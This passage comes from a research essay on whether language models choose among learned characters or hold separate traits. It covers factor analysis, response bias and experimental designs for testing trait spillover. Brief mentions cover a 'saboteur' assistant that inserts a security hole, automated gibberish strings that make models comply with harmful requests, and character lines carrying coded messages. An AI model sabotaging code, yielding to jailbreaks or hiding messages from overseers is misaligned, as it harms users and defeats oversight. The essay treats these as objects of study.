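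5. Spillover shrinks when the context gives another explanation for the trained behaviour.

The first prediction depends on a model learning which traits go together and using that knowledge in new situations. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that models do this by grouping writers who share features into personas, which lets them predict how a writer will behave in contexts where the training data never showed that writer. It reports supporting evidence from language models and from an artificial setup.

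To test the first prediction properly, researchers also need to know which traits go together in text, without relying on the trait scores they want to explain. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) offers a possible method. It infers a character's traits from dialogue and compares them with human ratings. For Michael Corleone, the gangster in *The Godfather*, the inferred traits and human ratings correlated at 0.77 across 195 traits. For 7% of characters the correlation was negative, which the paper attributes to fiction in which people talk differently from how they are. This is a problem for traits such as honesty, because a method that reads only dialogue would rate a convincing swindler as honest and warm.

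The second prediction is hard to test because a prompt rarely fixes a character completely. Suppose an instruction raises the professional's probability from 0.8 to 0.99 in the two-character example. The correlation between honesty and warmth falls from 0.85 to 0.26 rather than to zero, because the saboteur still appears in one of every hundred conversations. A small correlation under one prompt therefore doesn't refute the prediction, though a correlation that stayed just as large under every prompt would count strongly against it.

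The correlation between traits also depends on how researchers give the questionnaire. If they present each statement alone, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, a model may choose a character afresh each time, so its answers about honesty and warmth come from different choices. Repeated runs under one prompt would then show no correlation between the traits, even if the character determined every answer. To see the correlation within a prompt, researchers have to measure both traits in the same conversation. Traits can still correlate across prompts when each statement is presented alone, because a prompt can make the professional more likely for all the statements.

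*Latent variables analysis in person-oriented research* (2023) gives an example from psychology of a factor analysis whose results don't hold for subpopulations. On the character-selection view, this should happen routinely with language models.

On the third prediction, changing the sample can even reverse a correlation, as it did earlier when a rude inspector and a charming swindler replaced two of the four made-up characters. Writing a set of characters for a test therefore partly decides the result. *Setoka* (2026), a benchmark for personalized assistants, makes this decision openly. It creates artificial users by drawing each user's traits together, using correlations from studies of people, and warns that drawing each trait independently may distort the resulting personalities. Either method is reasonable, but the choice between them determines whether the users' traits are correlated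 before any language model has answered a question.

The fourth prediction also limits what reweighting can do. A mixture's average scores must lie between the scores of its characters. If a model mixes the professional, saboteur and flatterer and its average honesty is 0.6, its average warmth must be between 0.5 and 0.85. As its honesty approaches 0.9, its warmth must approach 0.8, because the professional is the only honest character of the three. No reweighting of these three produces an honest, cold assistant. Training could produce one only if the model had already learned a suitable character, or if training did something besides reweighting.

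The fifth prediction doesn't require the context to explain the act completely. Suppose the user asks for the security hole, and the professional complies with probability 0.3 and the saboteur with probability 0.9. If the model complies, the probability that it is playing the saboteur rises from 0.2 to 0.43, and expected warmth falls from 0.68 to 0.54, about a third of the drop that the unrequested act caused. Developers have added such requests to training examples, a method called inoculation prompting.

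### Why correlations cannot count characters

Suppose a researcher runs a factor analysis on only the correlations from the two-character example. A single factor with loadings of 0.24 for honesty, 0.24 for warmth and 0.12 for caution reproduces all of them. The product of two traits' loadings is their covariance, which is 0.0576 for honesty and warmth and 0.0288 for honesty and caution. Adding the noise variance of 0.01 to each trait's squared loading gives the correct variances too. The researcher would find one continuous quantity, perhaps call it "goodness", and have no sign that the data came from a choice between two characters.

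A choice among $K$ characters produces covariances between traits that $K-1$ factors can also produce. The characters' deviations from the overall average, multiplied by their weights, add up to zero, so the last deviation follows from the others. The characters can therefore vary in at most $K-1$ directions.

Lubke and Neale (2006), in *Distinguishing Between Latent Classes and Continuous Factors*, credit Bartholomew (1987) with this result. They add that a factor analysis of a population of six classes will probably yield five factors that fit well, and refer to Molenaar and von Eye's *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994) for an illustration. So when researchers find five well-fitting factors in a language model's answers, they may have found five dispositions or six characters, and they can't tell which from the correlations alone.

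It may not always matter whether a factor or a set of classes better describes the choice of character. *R²A*, which divides behaviour into the selection of a character and its realization, treats the selected character as a continuous state rather than one item on a list. A model might choose from a range of assistants between the professional and the saboteur. A factor would then describe the choice better than two classes, but honesty and warmth would still depend on the same choice. It matters more whether one trait can change while the others stay the same, which depends on what happens when somebody changes the model.

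### Evidence beyond correlations

The full distribution of scores contains more information than the correlations do. Scores from two distinct characters may form two clumps, and they may also be lopsided. In the two-character example, honesty scores have a skewness of about −1.2 if the noise is symmetric, because most are high and a minority are far below the rest. Scores produced by a normally distributed factor with normal noise have a skewness of zero. Skewness is one of the *higher moments* of a distribution, which use the third and higher powers of the distances from the average, whereas covariances use only products of two such distances.

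Lubke and Neale tested how well such information works by generating artificial scores on ten variables from known structures. They fitted several statistical models to the scores and chose between them with a standard criterion that rewards good fit and penalizes complexity. In one test, the true structure was two classes, 1.5 standard deviations apart, with about 200 cases in each. The criterion never ranked the correct model first. When the classes were 3 standard deviations apart, it ranked the correct model first 97% of the time.

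The professional and the saboteur are 9 standard deviations apart across all three traits combined, so they are easy to distinguish. The characters a model actually portrays probably overlap much more. A model might portray one helpful assistant who is slightly too eager to please and another who is slightly too blunt, and their scores could easily look like those of one character whose behavior varies.

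A continuous factor can also be mistaken for separate classes. When Lubke and Neale generated data from a single continuous factor but considered only models with classes, the best-fitting model had three classes that didn't exist. Larger samples made this mistake more likely. When they also considered factor models, the correct model had the best fit 93% of the time. A study that groups a language model's answers into clusters will therefore tend to find clusters, and it should report whether a factor model fits as well.

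*On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile model* (2011) found that when the data come from one normally distributed factor, a fitted model with two classes reproduces the variances but underestimates the covariances. The two models can in theory produce the same covariances, but the usual fitting method uses the whole distribution, so the estimates may differ.

Such tests require care in language models. Lubke and Neale warn that an analysis can find too many classes when scores within a class aren't normally distributed. Chat models often score near the top of a scale, as GPT-4 did on agreeableness, and scores that can't go any higher will be lopsided even with a single character.

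Clusters may also come from the prompts. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) sorted simulated personalities into groups and checked whether the groups matched the personas in the prompts. On a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement was 0.73 when the descriptions contained little more than age, gender and occupation, and 0.98 when they were more detailed. Most of the improvement came from pairs of personas that had been hard to tell apart. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found the opposite, that richer descriptions made personas harder to distinguish, so the effect of detail seems to depend on the personas or the measurement method.

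Neither result shows whether the model itself chooses from a limited number of characters. The researchers supplied a few distinct descriptions, and a model that set every trait separately would also produce clusters if each description led it to set the traits differently. Clusters would be stronger evidence if they appeared in repeated answers to a single prompt that didn't mention a character, or across many copies of a model trained on the same examples in different orders.

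Interventions are even more informative, because if changing a model's honesty also changes its warmth, the connection isn't just a result of which cases a researcher chose to compare. But spillover can have causes other than character. *Stories in Space* (2026) found that steering a model towards sadness also affected its belief in anger. The model may associate sad people with anger. Or the directions for sadness and anger may overlap because both emotions are unpleasant, which would make it hard to steer one without the other even in text with no person in it.

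The pattern of spillover is therefore more useful than the amount. If honesty and warmth have a fixed overlap, lowering honesty should always move warmth in the same direction. Character selection predicts that warmth will fall if the training examples suggest a saboteur and rise slightly if they suggest a flatterer. Researchers could train one copy of a model on harmful lies and another on false compliments, make sure that honesty falls equally in both, and compare their warmth on unrelated tasks. Because false compliments are warm, the researchers would also have to check that the second copy hadn't just learned to write more of them.

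### Three rival explanations

The separate-traits view can also explain correlations between traits. A model may have learned from text which traits go together, so that the word "swindler" in a prompt lowers honesty, warmth and diligence all at once, even though each trait can also change on its own. This view then predicts the same correlations across prompted characters as character selection does, and both predict that the correlations shrink when the prompt stays the same.

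The two views predict different results when someone trains a model to change a single trait. If traits are separate, training for honesty should not change warmth, as long as the training examples aren't also more or less warm. If training selects a character, warmth should change too, unless the examples happen to favour characters whose changes in warmth cancel out.

Response bias works quite differently. Suppose a model has a habit of agreeing with statements, and the strength $b$ of this habit varies between conversations. Let $k_i$ be the share of regular items for trait $i$ minus the share of reversed items. The habit shifts the trait score by $k_i b$, and contributes a covariance of

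$$k_i\,k_j\,\text{var}(b)$$

between two traits. If both scales use only regular items, $k$ is 1 for each and the habit makes the scores rise together. If one scale uses only reversed items, its $k$ is −1 and the habit makes the scores move in opposite directions. With equal numbers of regular and reversed items, $k$ is zero and the covariance disappears.

Response bias predicts that correlations between traits depend on how the test's designers worded the items, regardless of what the traits mean. It also predicts that the correlations won't appear in behavioural tests that don't involve agreeing with statements. But response bias can itself be part of the character, since an eager-to-please character would agree with more statements than a grumpy one. Reversed items would still remove the effect of this habit on the scores, but that effect would reflect how the character really behaves.

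The last rival explanation is that developers may reward several traits together. If trait $i$ rises by $g_i$ for each unit of such training, and models differ in the amount of training $r$ they received, then traits $i$ and $j$ have a covariance of $g_i\,g_j\,\text{var}(r)$ across models. This is also a single-factor pattern, so a factor analysis can give the same result for a two-way choice of character, a habit of agreeing or a shared reward.

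If joint rewards cause the correlations between traits, the effect should appear mostly in comparisons across models or stages of training. Joint rewards don't explain why traits would move together when one finished model plays different characters. The correlations should also differ between developers who reward different things. If a company rewards blunt honesty, its models should become more honest and less warm during training, even if honest people in the pretraining text tend to be warm. Character selection predicts that the habits of people in that text will still have some influence, and that base models will show the same connections between traits if researchers can measure them.

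If rewards always raise honesty and warmth together, the network may learn to control both through shared machinery. Later training aimed only at honesty would then change warmth too, much as it would under character selection, which makes the two explanations harder to tell apart. Training on a different mixture of rewards should change a connection learned from rewards, whereas one learned from text should already exist before post-training.

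The rivals compare as follows:

| Evidence | Choice of character | Separate traits | Response bias | Joint rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation across prompted characters | Follows which traits go together in text | The same, if a prompt sets several traits | Depends on the number of reversed items | None from the rewards alone |
| Correlation within one character | Near zero | Near zero | Remains if the habit varies | Near zero within one model |
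| Training aimed at one trait | Other traits usually move | Other traits stay put | Questionnaire scores may move without any change in behaviour | Other traits stay put, unless earlier rewards linked them |
| The same training, but the user asked for the behaviour | Other traits move less | Other traits stay put in both cases | No clear prediction | No difference if the rewards are the same |

The explanations can all be partly true of one model. Its questionnaire scores might rise together because it tends to agree with statements, while its behaviour changes because of a choice of character, and its developer might also have rewarded honesty and warmth together. Correlations across prompted characters are the easiest evidence to collect, but they do little to separate the two main views, because both predict the same correlations. Training one trait and measuring the others takes more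 work but separates the views much better, particularly when researchers repeat the training with a context that explains the behaviour.

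## What would show that two traits are separate

Researchers can agree about every result and still disagree about whether honesty and warmth are separate in a model, because "separate" has at least four meanings:

- Imperfect correlation: the two scores don't always rise and fall together.
- Free combination: the model can portray any mix of the two traits, including honest and cold or dishonest and warm.
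- Independent change: someone can change one trait while the other stays where it was.
- Uniform effect: an intervention that makes one character more honest makes every character more honest.

A developer who wants a warmer model that is just as honest needs independent change. The other three don't guarantee it.

### How the meanings come apart

The correlation between two traits doesn't show whether they are separate. Two lamps with separate switches correlate perfectly if their owner always turns them on and off together, yet anyone could change one alone. Conversely, in the flatterer example, honesty and warmth correlated at only 0.48 even without noise, although a single choice of character settled both.

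Even if a model can portray every combination of two traits, training that changes one may also change the other. Suppose prompts can get a model to portray all four mixes of honest or dishonest with warm or cold, but most of the dishonest characters it has learned are cold. Training it on lies told in a neutral tone will still make it colder, because most of the characters that become more likely are cold. Conversely, a developer might make the Assistant slightly more honest without changing its warmth, but then find that nothing produces an assistant that is both extremely honest and very cold.

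An intervention could also raise honesty by one point and warmth by half a point in every character. That effect would be uniform, but the two traits would still change together. Another intervention could make the Assistant more honest without making it less warm, but do nothing when the model plays a swindler.

### Producing combinations on request

*Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) comes close to testing free combination. Its prompts give the model a number for each of five personality traits, and the model then takes a questionnaire. The correlations between requested and measured scores were close to 1, although Llama 3 8B's openness scores matched the requested ones poorly. But a model given a low number for agreeableness can pass this test just by giving low ratings to agreeable statements.

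Models do worse when they have to act on their assigned traits than when they answer surveys. In *AgentPersonaBench* (2026), models play users with particular traits in surveys, chats, websites and apps. For food preferences, the median pass rate fell from 81.2% in surveys to 49.3% in chats. Models also did worse when they had to portray several traits at once. The median pass rate fell from 72.7% with one trait to 44.4% with several for sports, and from 85.5% to 52.2% for culture. Some of the drop with several traits may be arithmetic. If a trial passes only when every trait is right, and each trait independently passes 72.7% of the time, a trial with two traits will pass 53% of the time and a trial with three will pass 38% of the time.

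*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) reports that HER-32B, a role-play model, refuses some personas as contradictory. This suggests that traits can't always be combined freely in practice, but the model might have been able to play the personas it refused.

### A charming liar

If a model convincingly plays a warm liar when prompted, this does not show that warmth and honesty are separate traits. Fiction is full of confidence tricksters and flattering courtiers, so a model that selects a whole character could select a warm liar. Both views therefore predict that the prompt will work. Success would be informative only if the combination were rare in text.

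If a model plays a warm liar badly, that wouldn't settle the matter either, because the model may have learned not to deceive whichever character it plays. *Too Good to be Bad* attributes models' trouble with deceitful villains to safety training, which teaches models to avoid deceit, and reports that they did better with arrogant or ambitious villains. Rarity is a poor explanation for the trouble, because deceitful villains are very common in fiction.

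### Habits that survive every change of character

If a habit stays the same when a model plays a judge, a swindler and a pirate, it can't come from the choice of character. It seems to belong to the network, like the filter against sexual content. For example, models that reason at length often produce an answer, write "wait", and then produce another. The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that this routine has nothing to do with personas, though a persona can affect which answers the model produces and which one it picks.

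Automated searches can find strings of near-gibberish that make a model comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues doubt that these strings make the Assistant seem like a more compliant character, and compare their effect to getting the author of a story drunk.

*ANIMASK* (2026) measured how much of a character's behaviour comes from the model's defaults by comparing characters' decisions in simulated story worlds with what the same model did without the persona. At about three quarters of the decision points, the persona called for what the model would have done anyway. On a measure of how much the persona changed decisions, models scored between 0.07 and 0.18. A character could describe its personality accurately in an interview and then make the default choice, so an interview-based trait score may change with the character while the decisions stay the same. Personas did affect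 decisions when they clashed with the default. When a persona called for crossing a line, characters did so 79% to 87% of the time under five models and 64% of the time under GPT.

*Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) found a similar split in a very small test with two prompts. Two characters built on the same model gave much the same core advice, but the sceptical one added precautions, such as documenting a coworker's behaviour before involving a manager.

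A trait that survives one change of character is much weaker evidence of separate traits than one that survives every change. *More Than Just Style* (2026) trained models towards one side of a personality typology, such as "Feeling" rather than "Thinking", and then told them to behave like the other side. The trained preference still showed in 73.9% of 138 comparisons. A choice of character can explain this. Suppose training triples the odds that the model portrays a "Feeling" character, and the opposing prompt divides those odds by ten. The same prompt divides an untrained model's odds by ten, so the trained model's odds are still three times the untrained model's.

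To show that a habit belongs to the network, researchers would need to find it in very different characters, and preferably also in text without a character, such as a table of figures. Even then, the habit might have spread from the Assistant to everything else the model writes. Two habits that both belong to the network may also depend on each other, so showing that they belong to it wouldn't be enough to show that they are separate traits.

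### Traits that move apart

The strongest evidence that two traits are separate would be a change in one without the other, even though the two usually appear together in ordinary text. Suppose that generous people in text are nearly always kind, and that researchers train a model to divide money more generously in a game, using examples that contain no conversation. If the model then became more generous in other situations too, but no kinder, that would suggest the two traits are separate.

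Character selection predicts that kindness will rise too, and the separate-traits view predicts that it won't. One can express the strength of the evidence as a ratio of how probable each view made the result. With made-up probabilities,

$$\frac{P(\text{kindness unchanged}\mid\text{separate traits})}{P(\text{kindness unchanged}\mid\text{character selection})}=\frac{0.8}{0.1}=8$$

The result would multiply the odds in favour of separate traits by eight. For the warm liar, both probabilities might be 0.9, so the ratio would be 1 and the odds would not change.

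The result is weak evidence for separate traits if something in the context explains the generosity, such as a rule that forces players to share. Kindness scores must also have room to rise, which is a problem with chat models that already score near the top of the scale. Finally, the examples might favour several characters whose differences in kindness cancel out. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the training with very different examples of generosity, since the differences are unlikely to cancel out exactly every time.

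A fall in kindness would be even harder to explain by a choice among familiar characters. But we wouldn't expect separate traits to produce a fall either, so researchers would have to find out what in the training had lowered kindness.

### Experiments on incongruous characters

An incongruous character has traits or opinions that seldom occur together in text. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, ran an early experiment on such characters with Llama 2, Tülu 2 and GPT-3.5. They used a US opinion survey to pair social groups with opinions, and called a pair incongruous if members of the group were less likely to hold the opinion, as with a liberal who supports more military spending. The models wrote statements that such a person would agree with, and GPT-4 judged which of two opposing opinions each statement supported.

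The table shows the average percentage of statements that supported the requested opinion:

| Topic | No group mentioned | Congruous group | Incongruous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

Models were 9.7 percentage points worse on average with incongruous characters than with congruous ones. Mentioning a congruous group made almost no difference, so the gap comes from the incongruity. GPT-3.5 had almost no gap on race and gender, but on politics it fell from 100% with congruous characters to 83.5% with incongruous ones. All these models are now old, so the sizes of the gaps are mainly of historical interest.

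The experiment supports the weak version of the claim about characters, in which models use one attribute as evidence about another, but it doesn't distinguish character selection from separate traits. The word "liberal" may push the opinion on military spending one way while the rest of the prompt pushes it the other way, and this doesn't require a whole character. The characters also weren't very rare. Liu and colleagues calculate that 44.5% of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

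*Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (Chu, Pong and colleagues, 2026) aims to make models better at playing such characters. The researchers gave a model a person's backstory and asked it to predict that person's survey answers. They then trained small additions to the model that summarize the backstory and move the summary closer to the person's real answers and further from the wrong ones. Average accuracy across seven topics rose from 28.8% to 40.7% for Llama 3.1 8B, and by similar amounts for two other models.

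A failed prompt doesn't show that a combination is out of reach, because training may still produce it. But the accuracy figures combine congruous and incongruous answers. Before training, all three models scored exactly 13.8% on politics, which suggests they were giving nearly everyone the same answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the models starting to use the backstory at all. Chu and colleagues also didn't test whether learning an unusual opinion changed the character's other traits, so the training could have changed only that opinion or produced a new character.

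A third approach is to change one attribute and leave the rest of a character alone. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, did this with 57 attributes, including tolerance of risk. The model had to choose between answers A and B, and they measured its preference as

$$z=\log P(A)-\log P(B)$$

The effect of an attribute is the change in $z$ when only that attribute changes. It was measured first with the attribute alone in the prompt, and then with the attribute inside a long profile that otherwise stayed the same. In base models, the effect inside the profile was 2% to 10% as large as the effect with the attribute alone.

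This counts against a uniform effect, at least for changes made by prompting. Character selection can explain why the effect varies. Suppose a model starts with even odds between two characters, who choose A with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and a sentence about risk multiplies the odds of the first character by four. Then $z$ rises from 0 to 1.05. If a long profile has already raised the first character's probability to 0.99, the same sentence raises $z$ only from 2.11 to 2.18, which is 6% of the first increase.

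But a model with separate traits might also respond less to one sentence among many. Zhou and colleagues say they can't rule out effects of prompt length or of where they inserted the sentence. The effects were also small enough to be sensitive to numerical precision, and rerunning the calculation at higher precision changed some results for one model.

### Are rare combinations merely harder to portray?

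A model may do badly with an incongruous character because it has no such character to select, because it selects the right character but portrays it poorly, or because it has separate traits but struggles with instructions that seem to conflict. The score for the requested trait can be equally low in all three cases. We can't distinguish these cases from the experiment by Liu and colleagues because its judge had only two opinions to choose from, so a muddled statement and a confident statement of the stereotype could both count as the wrong opinion.

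The traits that the prompt doesn't specify would be more informative. Suppose a prompt asks for an honest, cold assistant and the model produces a fairly warm one. If the model has defaulted to a familiar kind of honest person, its patience and humour should also fit that kind of person. If it is only portraying the requested character badly, those traits should be less clear or vary more between attempts.

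Researchers could also include characters that are rare but not contradictory, such as a left-handed beekeeper who dislikes jazz. Few texts describe such a person, but none of the three attributes makes the others less likely. If models portray the beekeeper well and the honest, cold assistant badly, rarity alone can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues also found that models with more extensive post-training produced the requested opinions more often, which they attribute to better instruction following. This suggests that at least some of the difficulty comes from a lack of skill.

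### A crossed experiment

A better experiment would take many characters, apply the same intervention on honesty to each, and measure every trait before and after. If $\Delta_i(c)$ is the change in trait $i$ when the model plays character $c$, we can write

$$\Delta_i(c)=\alpha_i+\beta_i(c)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the average change across characters and $\beta_i(c)$ is the difference between character $c$ and that average. For honesty, $\alpha_i$ is the *main effect* of the intervention, and the values of $\beta_i(c)$ are its *interaction* with character. For any other trait, $\alpha_i$ is the average spillover and $\beta_i(c)$ shows how the spillover depends on the character.

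The table below uses the judge, nurse, bully and swindler from earlier to show what to look for. Each cell gives the change in honesty, then the change in agreeableness. In the last column, the intervention moves half of each character's probability to the judge.

| Character | Separate traits | Fixed link between traits | Choice of character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | +1, 0 | +1, +0.5 | 0, 0 |
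| Nurse | +1, 0 | +1, +0.5 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| Bully | +1, 0 | +1, +0.5 | +1.5, +1.5 |
| Swindler | +1, 0 | +1, +0.5 | +2, +1 |
| Average | +1, 0 | +1, +0.5 | +1, +0.5 |

The main effect is the same in all three columns. Average spillover rules out separate traits, but only the results for individual characters can distinguish a fixed link from a choice of character. As they move towards the judge, the nurse becomes less agreeable and the bully becomes more agreeable, which a fixed link couldn't produce.

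An interaction in honesty alone would be weaker evidence. A judge who already scores 6 out of 7 has little room to improve, so even separate traits would produce some interaction. Researchers should also use behavioural tests to rule out response bias.

Researchers could also vary how firmly the prompt fixes each character. If an intervention changes honesty by changing the choice of character, it should have less effect when a detailed profile leaves little doubt about who the character is. If it acts on honesty directly, the profile should matter much less. Training or steering would be better for this test than adding a sentence to the prompt, because a long profile could weaken that sentence's effect.

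Two studies have already tested parts of this design. Zhou and colleagues combined a character's country with a preference that was sometimes relevant to the question. When the preference was relevant, training reduced the relative influence of country in three models, increased it in one, and had no clear effect in two. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* fitted a formula to predict one persona's preferences from the model's internal activity, then applied it to other personas. In all 30 pairings of six personas, the predictions leaned towards the persona the formula was fitted to. With the tested persona's own preferences controlled for, the predictions' correlation with the original persona's preferences still averaged 0.67. So the formula doesn't transfer cleanly between personas. An intervention that changes a trait might transfer better or worse than a formula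 that reads it.

### Can character selection explain anything?

Character selection can explain any change in trait scores if its defenders can add characters after seeing the result. If a model becomes honest and cold, they can say it has become a stern judge, or a kindly nurse if it becomes honest and warm. With two traits, three characters are enough, provided their average scores form a triangle around the model's current scores. Changing the characters' probabilities can then move the two scores in any direction. For ten traits, eleven suitable characters are enough.

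Marks and colleagues give examples of what would count against their model, including behaviour extremely unlike that of any person or character in the training text, and a character's lines serving some purpose other than portraying the character, such as carrying coded messages. But they concede that it is "often difficult to adjudicate" whether a behaviour is evidence for their model, and they explain several awkward cases as limited ability or bugs. They also say training on wrong medical answers could favour either a malicious Assistant or a sarcastic one. Those two characters should differ in humour and warmth, so an experiment could tell them apart, but only if someone says in advance which one to expect.

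Researchers could choose the characters and set their trait averages before the test. This is feasible, since *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) compiled 406 fictional characters, each with five trait scores, before looking for matching patterns in a model's internal activity. A language model supplied those scores, but human ratings would be safer for a test of character selection because two language models may share the same mistaken idea of a character. Researchers would then need to check that the tested model portrays each character as the ratings describe.

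Even a fixed list of characters makes a weak test if it is long relative to the number of traits. With 406 characters, there are 405 probabilities to adjust and only five trait scores to explain, so almost any result within the characters' range will fit. Three characters and ten traits make a much harder test, because two adjustable probabilities have to account for ten changes.

With a long list, researchers also have to predict which characters the intervention will favour. They could prompt the model to play each character and measure how likely that character is to produce the training examples. Bayes' rule would then give each character's new probability, and researchers could use these probabilities to calculate the expected change in every trait before training began. The only number left to fit would be the overall strength of the training. Researchers could still explain away a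 failed prediction by saying the model played some characters poorly, so they should test how well it plays each one and exclude the failures before they see the main results.

They would probably have to do this separately for each model. Zhou and colleagues measured how training changed the effects of attributes in one model, then used that pattern to predict the changes in another, adjusting only its overall strength. In 40 of 42 cases, this predicted worse than assuming that training had scaled every effect equally. They tested all their predictions on new questions, because a more flexible formula can always fit the original questions at least as well. A test of character selection should also use new questions, and compare the results with those of a separate-traits model that has as many adjustable numbers.

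Under these conditions, the character-selection view can clearly fail. A defender could still explain a failure by saying that the list lacked the right character. This is reasonable once, provided that the longer list then has to predict the next experiment. The separate-traits view needs a similar safeguard, because its defenders can explain any spillover by saying that the training examples contained a trace of the second trait. People should rate the examples for every trait before training starts.

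## Correlations between questionnaire scores

Few researchers have run experiments like that. Most studies give questionnaires to many models, or to one model playing many characters, and correlate the scores. This shows only how much the scores vary together. Some studies also change who is supposed to be answering, which comes closer to testing character selection.

### One component across 45 questionnaires

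Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 50 chat models 45 questionnaires on topics including personality, anxiety, moral values, inner speech and satisfaction with life. They presented each statement on its own, and the model replied with a number. They then reduced each questionnaire to one score per model and looked for principal components.

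The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance between models and the second for 12.0%. The first correlated, positively or negatively, with 32 of the 45 scores at a strength above 0.50. If the scores were unrelated, the largest component would account for only about 8% of the variance by chance in a sample of this size.

The researchers didn't score the questionnaires as a psychologist would. They let the models' answers determine how much each statement counted, so each score roughly follows the main way in which models differ on that questionnaire. Even an inventory designed to measure five traits gets a single score. The 47.1% therefore means that the main difference between models is much the same from one questionnaire to the next. This is weaker evidence that the scores all measure one thing than it appears, because it leaves open whether honesty and warmth, scored in the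 ordinary way, would correlate.

The component may also be a large share of a small amount of variation between models. *Personality Without Persons?* gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models from 49 families, and differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores. Four of the five traits also merged in the responses. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) similarly found that the hidden structure in models' answers was largely arbitrary and very unlike the structure in human answers. The human trait names therefore seem to describe the differences between models poorly.

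The first component is smaller when the analysis uses single statements. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that the component accounted for 19.2% of the variance across 1,308 statements. Noise explains part of the drop. When the 50 models got the same statement twice, the two sets of answers correlated at only about 0.53.

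### What the component measures

Models that score high on the component tend to agree with statements such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming" and "I am confused about how I feel". To find out what such statements have in common, Plisiecki and colleagues asked three psychology students to rate 289 of them on six qualities. Two of these mattered. A statement correlated more strongly with the component if it described inner experience (a standardized coefficient of 0.23) and less strongly if agreeing with it would make a person look good (−0.41). So a high-scoring model tends to agree with descriptions of an inner life, including unflattering ones. However, all six ratings together explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly statements correlated with the component.

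That figure may be too low because the questionnaires' number scales don't all run in the same direction. "I often feel lonely because I have few close friends" had a correlation of −0.63 with the component, but it comes from a well-being questionnaire on which 1 means "strongly agree". The negative correlation therefore reflects more agreement, which is consistent with the items about overwhelming emotions. In their follow-up, Plisiecki and colleagues found that scales running in opposite directions had pushed near-synonyms to opposite ends of the second component, and that recoding the answers removed the problem. The direction of a scale doesn't affect a model's score on the component, but it does affect any analysis of which statements correlate with the component.

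A chat model can answer a question about whether its heart races either as a person would or as a program that has no heart. If some models do the first and others do the second, this one difference will affect scores on dozens of questionnaires. It would be a very coarse choice of character, between a human respondent and a machine.

### Asking every model to play the same person

The researchers tested this idea by repeating all the questionnaires with an instruction to answer as a typical human would. The variance between models on a typical statement fell by about 61%. The researchers also asked each model to answer as itself, using whatever in its own workings came closest to the state in question. Under that instruction, the variance rose by about 20%, and the first component still accounted for 41.3% of the variance in questionnaire scores.

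In the follow-up, the convergence came mostly from the low-scoring models, whose answers changed more when they played a typical human. It tested 41 of the original models on a new scale of 24 statements about distress, loss of control and personal flaws. Among the quarter of models with the lowest scores, the rate of agreement with distress statements, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.19 when they answered as themselves and 0.47 when they played a typical human. The highest quarter went from 0.54 to 0.58, so the gap between the two groups shrank from 0.35 to 0.11. Chance accounts for little of this, because the models' scores on the original items correlated at 0.93 with their scores eight months earlier. The low scorers can evidently produce the human answer but don't give it when answering as themselves.

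Character selection predicts that the correlations between scores will shrink once every model plays the same respondent. A fall in variance alone would not show this, because if the variance of all 45 scores fell by 61% and their correlations stayed the same, the component's share would still be 47.1%. Plisiecki and colleagues do not report the component's share under the human instruction. They do report that the statements on which disagreement fell most also tended to lose weight in their questionnaire's main score, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of −0.22).

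The follow-up has better evidence. It compared the two largest components from the ordinary condition with the two largest from each of the other conditions, where 1 is a perfect match. The matches were 0.88 and 0.68 when the models answered as themselves under the alternative instruction, but 0.55 and 0.05 when they played a typical human. So the pattern that dominates when models answer as themselves largely breaks down when they all play the same person.

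Character selection predicts this result, but separate traits can explain it too. The models were told to rely on general knowledge of human psychology and not to reflect their own nature. This turns a personality test into something like a quiz about what people are like, and fifty people with very different personalities would also give similar answers to such a quiz. A more informative test would use specific characters, for whom there is no average answer to look up. All 50 models could play an anxious accountant, then a cheerful nurse, then a vain actor, to see whether the component shrinks each time.

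### The case for response bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) argue in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* that the differences between models mostly reflect response bias rather than traits or characters.

Their argument compares the regular items for each trait, which they call forward items, with the reversed ones. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is a forward item and "I keep my cool" is a reverse item. Meyer and colleagues write respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$ as

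$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's trait, $b_i$ is the respondent's bias and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The sign $k_j$ is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item. The trait therefore pushes the answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, and the bias pushes them in the same direction.

Four made-up respondents on a scale from 1 to 5 show the difference:

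| Respondent | Trait | Bias | Average on forward items | Average on reverse items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Calm person | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Yes-sayer | 3 | +1 | 4 | 4 |
| No-sayer | 3 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

In a sample of worriers and calm people, the two averages have a correlation of −1. In a sample of yes-sayers and no-sayers, the correlation is +1. In general, if trait and bias are independent, the covariance between the two averages is

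$$\text{cov}(\bar R_f,\bar R_r)=\sigma_b^2-\sigma_\theta^2$$

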